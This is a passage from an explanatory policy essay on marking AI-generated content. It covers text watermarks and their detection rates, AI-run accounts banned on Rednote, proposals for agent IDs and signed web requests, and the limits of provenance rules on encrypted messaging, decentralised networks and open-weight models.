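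OpenAI found a similar pattern in its own tests. Its detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). The detector did substantially worse on mathematics, where the model has less choice of words.

### Marked text, closed detectors

The two companies that have explained their plans in most detail made different choices:

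| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Where it marks text | Worldwide | In the EU by default; elsewhere only if a business customer building on its models opts in |
| Method | A version of Google's SynthID-Text | Its own method, textGrain |
| Who can use the text detector | Regulators, police, media, researchers and similar bodies, plus some business customers | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

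Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company marks text everywhere because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. The watermark doesn't identify the user. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says Anthropic had extended the watermark to many older models by early December. On six of them, a customer who changes certain settings for how the model picks words may get text without a reliable watermark.

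The EU Code calls for only one kind of mark on plain text, since it cannot carry metadata, and exempts passages of 200 tokens or fewer. It also lets companies restrict their text detectors to verified experts until the technology improves. The European Commission's list of such experts includes fact-checkers and researchers but not platforms. Almost no reader will therefore see the result of a check, so r in the coverage formula is close to zero for text.

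The companies have a good reason for caution. OpenAI reports its detection rates at a target false-alarm rate of 1%. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, of which pupils wrote 900 and AI wrote 100 that pupils then edited. If the detector has that false-alarm rate and catches 17% of the edited essays, it will flag 17 of them and nine that pupils wrote themselves, so about a third of its flags will be wrong.

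Checking a text for several companies' watermarks would make false flags more common. Each company has its own key, so Puccetti suggests having a central verifier, or several independent ones, send each text to every participating company's detector. If ten detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts, and their errors were unrelated, almost 10% of those texts would get at least one false flag.

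Making watermarks harder to remove also makes it easier to blame an AI company for text that someone else has altered. If a watermark survives editing, someone can insert the word "not" into a marked answer, and the result will still carry the company's mark. Puccetti found that no existing method meets all the EU's requirements.

### The dispute over quality

The technology writer John Gruber (2026) objects to text watermarks on principle. *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so a tool should always choose the most precise word. Gruber accepts compromises for speed and cost because they benefit the user, but he says a hidden signal does not.

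His objection is strongest against methods that make some words more likely than the model would. Anthropic says its method changes only the source of the randomness. In Puccetti's simplified account of SynthID, the model draws eight candidates for the next token from its own probabilities, and three key-based rounds cut them to four, two and then one. If only one word fits, all eight candidates will probably be that word, so it will be chosen. This protects accuracy, and it also explains why factual passages and code carry little of the signal. Even without a watermark, the model draws words at random, so it doesn't reliably choose the best one.

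The evidence also favours Anthropic. CEPA, a think tank, describes a Google test on almost 20 million Gemini responses in which users rated watermarked answers just as highly as others. Ratings are a crude measure, though, and a careful writer might notice differences that most users miss. According to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU Code, says that watermarking reduces quality only in very short texts, which is why the Code exempts them.

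A more serious worry for users is what others will conclude from a watermark. According to Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*, many cancelled their subscriptions, some fearing that people would assume AI had done all the work. Anthropic says that light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words to detect. But a translation by Claude carries the full watermark, even if a person wrote the whole original. CEPA cites a British Council estimate that for every native speaker of English, about four people have learned it as an extra language. AI can help them polish their writing, but a detector can't distinguish the result from an article that AI invented.

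A mandate on toolmakers can therefore get them to mark long, unedited text, which may be enough for a researcher measuring how much of a website came from a particular company's models. To catch rewritten text, providers would have to store everything their models write and search it for near matches. The EU Code leaves such logging optional. If a law made it compulsory, people would lose much of the privacy of their conversations with AI, and a forger could still avoid the logging by running a model on a home computer.

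### Accounts that run themselves

An AI agent is a system that uses a model to take actions, such as posting, phoning or buying things, with little supervision. In early 2026 agents became a problem for Rednote, the Chinese social network. Li Jiaying (2026), in *Platforms tighten rules on AI-generated content*, links the problem to tools that followed OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Operators used AI to create accounts and inflate their popularity, then sold the accounts or used them to promote products.

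In March, Rednote banned accounts that AI tools register and run, and accounts whose posts come entirely from such tools. Ordinary accounts with occasional violations get a warning or reduced reach, according to TechNode's *Xiaohongshu targets AI-managed accounts in push to clean up content* (2026). OCPL reports that Rednote acted against more than 800,000 AI-managed accounts from January to April. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had penalised about 14,000 accounts over AI content by early March. Rednote's figure may be higher because it has a stronger commercial interest in keeping its users human, or because the two platforms count differently. Nobody has published the share of Rednote's bans that were mistakes.

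A provenance mark would not have solved Rednote's problem. The ban apparently applies even to an automated account that labels every post, because the deception is about who is taking part. To find such accounts, a platform has to study behaviour, such as when an account posts and how it replies. Chinese platforms must verify their users' identities, but this didn't prevent the problem because a verified person can hand an account to an agent or sell it.

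### Identifying agents

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed a more direct approach in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Each ID would belong to one instance of a system, such as an agent booking one holiday, and would link to information such as which company runs it and whether it has a safety certificate. They would prioritize systems that make payments or contact people. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues added ways to tie an agent's actions to a legally responsible person or company, and compared such shared infrastructure to the encryption websites rely on.

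A simpler version already exists for web traffic. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, began work in 2025 on a scheme called Web Bot Auth:

1. A company that runs agents publishes a public key on its own website.
2. Its agent signs each request to another site with the matching private key, including an expiry time so that nobody can reuse the signature later.
3. The other site fetches the public key, checks the signature, and decides whether to let the agent in.

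OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way. The signature identifies the company, not the customer. The proposals differ in who would issue the ID and what it would reveal:

| Method | Who issues it | Who checks it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed web request | The company running the agent | The website, or a security service acting for it | Whose agent sent the request |
| ID for each instance | The company running the agent, perhaps with an outside certifier | Whoever deals with the agent | Which instance it is and what is known about it |
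| Link to a responsible person | A bank, government or other identity checker | The other party, or an investigator after something goes wrong | Who must answer for the agent's actions |

Anyone with a web address can publish a key, so Web Bot Auth needs no central issuer. But websites still have to decide which companies' agents to admit, and many will leave this to a security service such as Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites. A small developer whose agent Cloudflare didn't recognise could lose access to much of the web.

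Agents that don't identify themselves are the harder problem. An agent running in someone's own browser can look just like that person, so a missing signature doesn't prove that a visitor is human. To exclude undeclared agents reliably, a site would have to make every visitor prove they are human, perhaps with anonymous credentials.

How much control is acceptable depends on what the agent does. Banks already know their customers, so requiring them to record which payments an agent made would reduce privacy only slightly. Phone companies already sign many calls, although the signature doesn't show whether a human is speaking. US regulators have also required consent for robocalls with AI voices since 2024. These are limited duties on companies that already act as gatekeepers. Applying the same approach to posting and reading online would require credentials for everyone, and people in an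 open society could no longer take part without an issuer's permission.

EU law relies on the toolmaker to disclose AI use in conversations. Uuk reports the Commission's advice that the AI Act does not treat agents as a separate category, but that its transparency rules apply when an agent is meant to interact with people or generate content. Those rules should cover a mainstream assistant that phones a restaurant, but they won't make a fraudster's agent disclose that it is an AI.

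### Messages that no operator can read

Services such as WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, which means that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. A mark in an encrypted photograph can't help the company that carries it. There are three places to check for one:

| Where the check happens | Who learns the result | Compatible with end-to-end encryption? |
|---|---|---|
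| On the operator's servers | The operator | No, because the operator must be able to read the file |
| In the recipient's app | Only the recipient | Yes |
| On the sender's device, with a report to the operator or police | People outside the conversation | Formally, but it removes much of the privacy that encryption provides |

The check in the recipient's app is much less intrusive than the other two. The app would read the mark after decrypting the picture and show a notice. Nothing would leave the phone. The sender's app would also have to keep the mark when it compresses the picture. California's platform law covers mass messaging services, and an encrypted service could probably comply this way.

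WhatsApp already does something comparable by keeping a count of forwards inside the encrypted message, so the app can label a message that people have forwarded many times without the company reading it. In April 2020 the app began limiting the forwarding of such messages to one chat at a time, and WhatsApp said their spread fell by 70%.

Signed metadata is the best kind of mark for the recipient's app to check, because most watermark detectors need a secret key. If every phone contained that key, attackers could extract it and use it to remove or forge watermarks. The app could instead send the picture to the AI company's detector, but then the picture would leave the conversation. The EU Code encourages providers to offer detectors that run on people's own devices, but it doesn't resolve this conflict.

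Apple's plan to scan photographs on iPhones shows why reporting from the device is controversial. In August 2021 the company announced that, before uploading photographs to its cloud service, iPhones would compare them with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images and would alert Apple after a number of matches. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Abelson and colleagues objected that a government could later add other material to the list, and that users couldn't verify what their phones were searching for. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. If such a system is too dangerous to use on images that are illegal to possess, the case for using it on lawful AI images is very weak.

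European courts may not allow the operator to check either. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held that forcing a messaging service to weaken encryption for all its users was disproportionate, even though Russia cited terrorism.

None of this would have stopped the Hong Kong video-call fraud. The criminals needed only one viewer, and they had no reason to use a tool that marked its output. Calling the supposed colleague back on a known number would have protected the victim better than a provenance law.

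### Networks and models without an operator

On a decentralised network such as Mastodon, thousands of people run their own servers and pass posts to each other. No server appears to come near California's threshold of two million monthly users, and fining one would have little effect on the rest. Apps for reading the network could show marks. Bluesky, a similar service, lets users subscribe to independent labelling services, one of which could read marks for them. These methods help people who want to know where a picture came from, but anyone can write an app that ignores the marks.

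To enforce a provenance mandate on every private channel, a state would have to control which apps people can install. In April 2024, Apple removed WhatsApp and Signal from its Chinese app store on the CAC's orders. China's degree of control over distribution takes away a private way to talk, even from people who never send AI-generated pictures.

A model running on someone's own computer is harder still to supervise. No outsider sees what it makes until the user shares it, so a law could guarantee marks only by monitoring the computer or restricting who may download the model. Text is especially difficult because a small open-weight model can rephrase an answer from ChatGPT or Claude and remove the watermark. Developers can train a model to produce watermarked text on its own, but *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu et al., 2024) found that further training on ordinary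 text can erase that ability.

### Companies instead of channels

These difficulties support the view that controlling a few AI companies is easier to justify than controlling channels. A duty to mark a product's output or sign an agent's requests applies to a company's own services, and a regulator can test compliance without reading anyone's messages. Because most people use models from a few companies, such a duty could cover a large share of ordinary AI text and most mainstream agents.

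The main objection is that this gives those companies, and any government that can pressure them, a great deal of power. With the text watermark, for example, an EU rule and Anthropic's engineering limits have together already changed how Claude chooses words for users in countries whose legislatures never voted on it. Anthropic and OpenAI also decide who may check a text for their watermarks, so a journalist they turn down has no other way to read them. If agents needed IDs from the same few companies to use ordinary websites, those companies could shut a competitor out of the market by refusing to issue IDs to its agents.

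Regulators can reduce that power without extending control to private channels. The EU Code makes restrictions on text detectors temporary and guarantees access for researchers and the media. Independent verifiers like those Puccetti describes could take over more of the checking, and websites could accept agent signatures from any company that meets published rules.

Open-weight models are a harder problem, because AI companies can't control them once people have downloaded them. Puccetti argues that governments should not respond by restricting the models' availability or use. Requiring a licence to download a model would inconvenience researchers and small businesses first, while a forger who already had a copy could keep using it.
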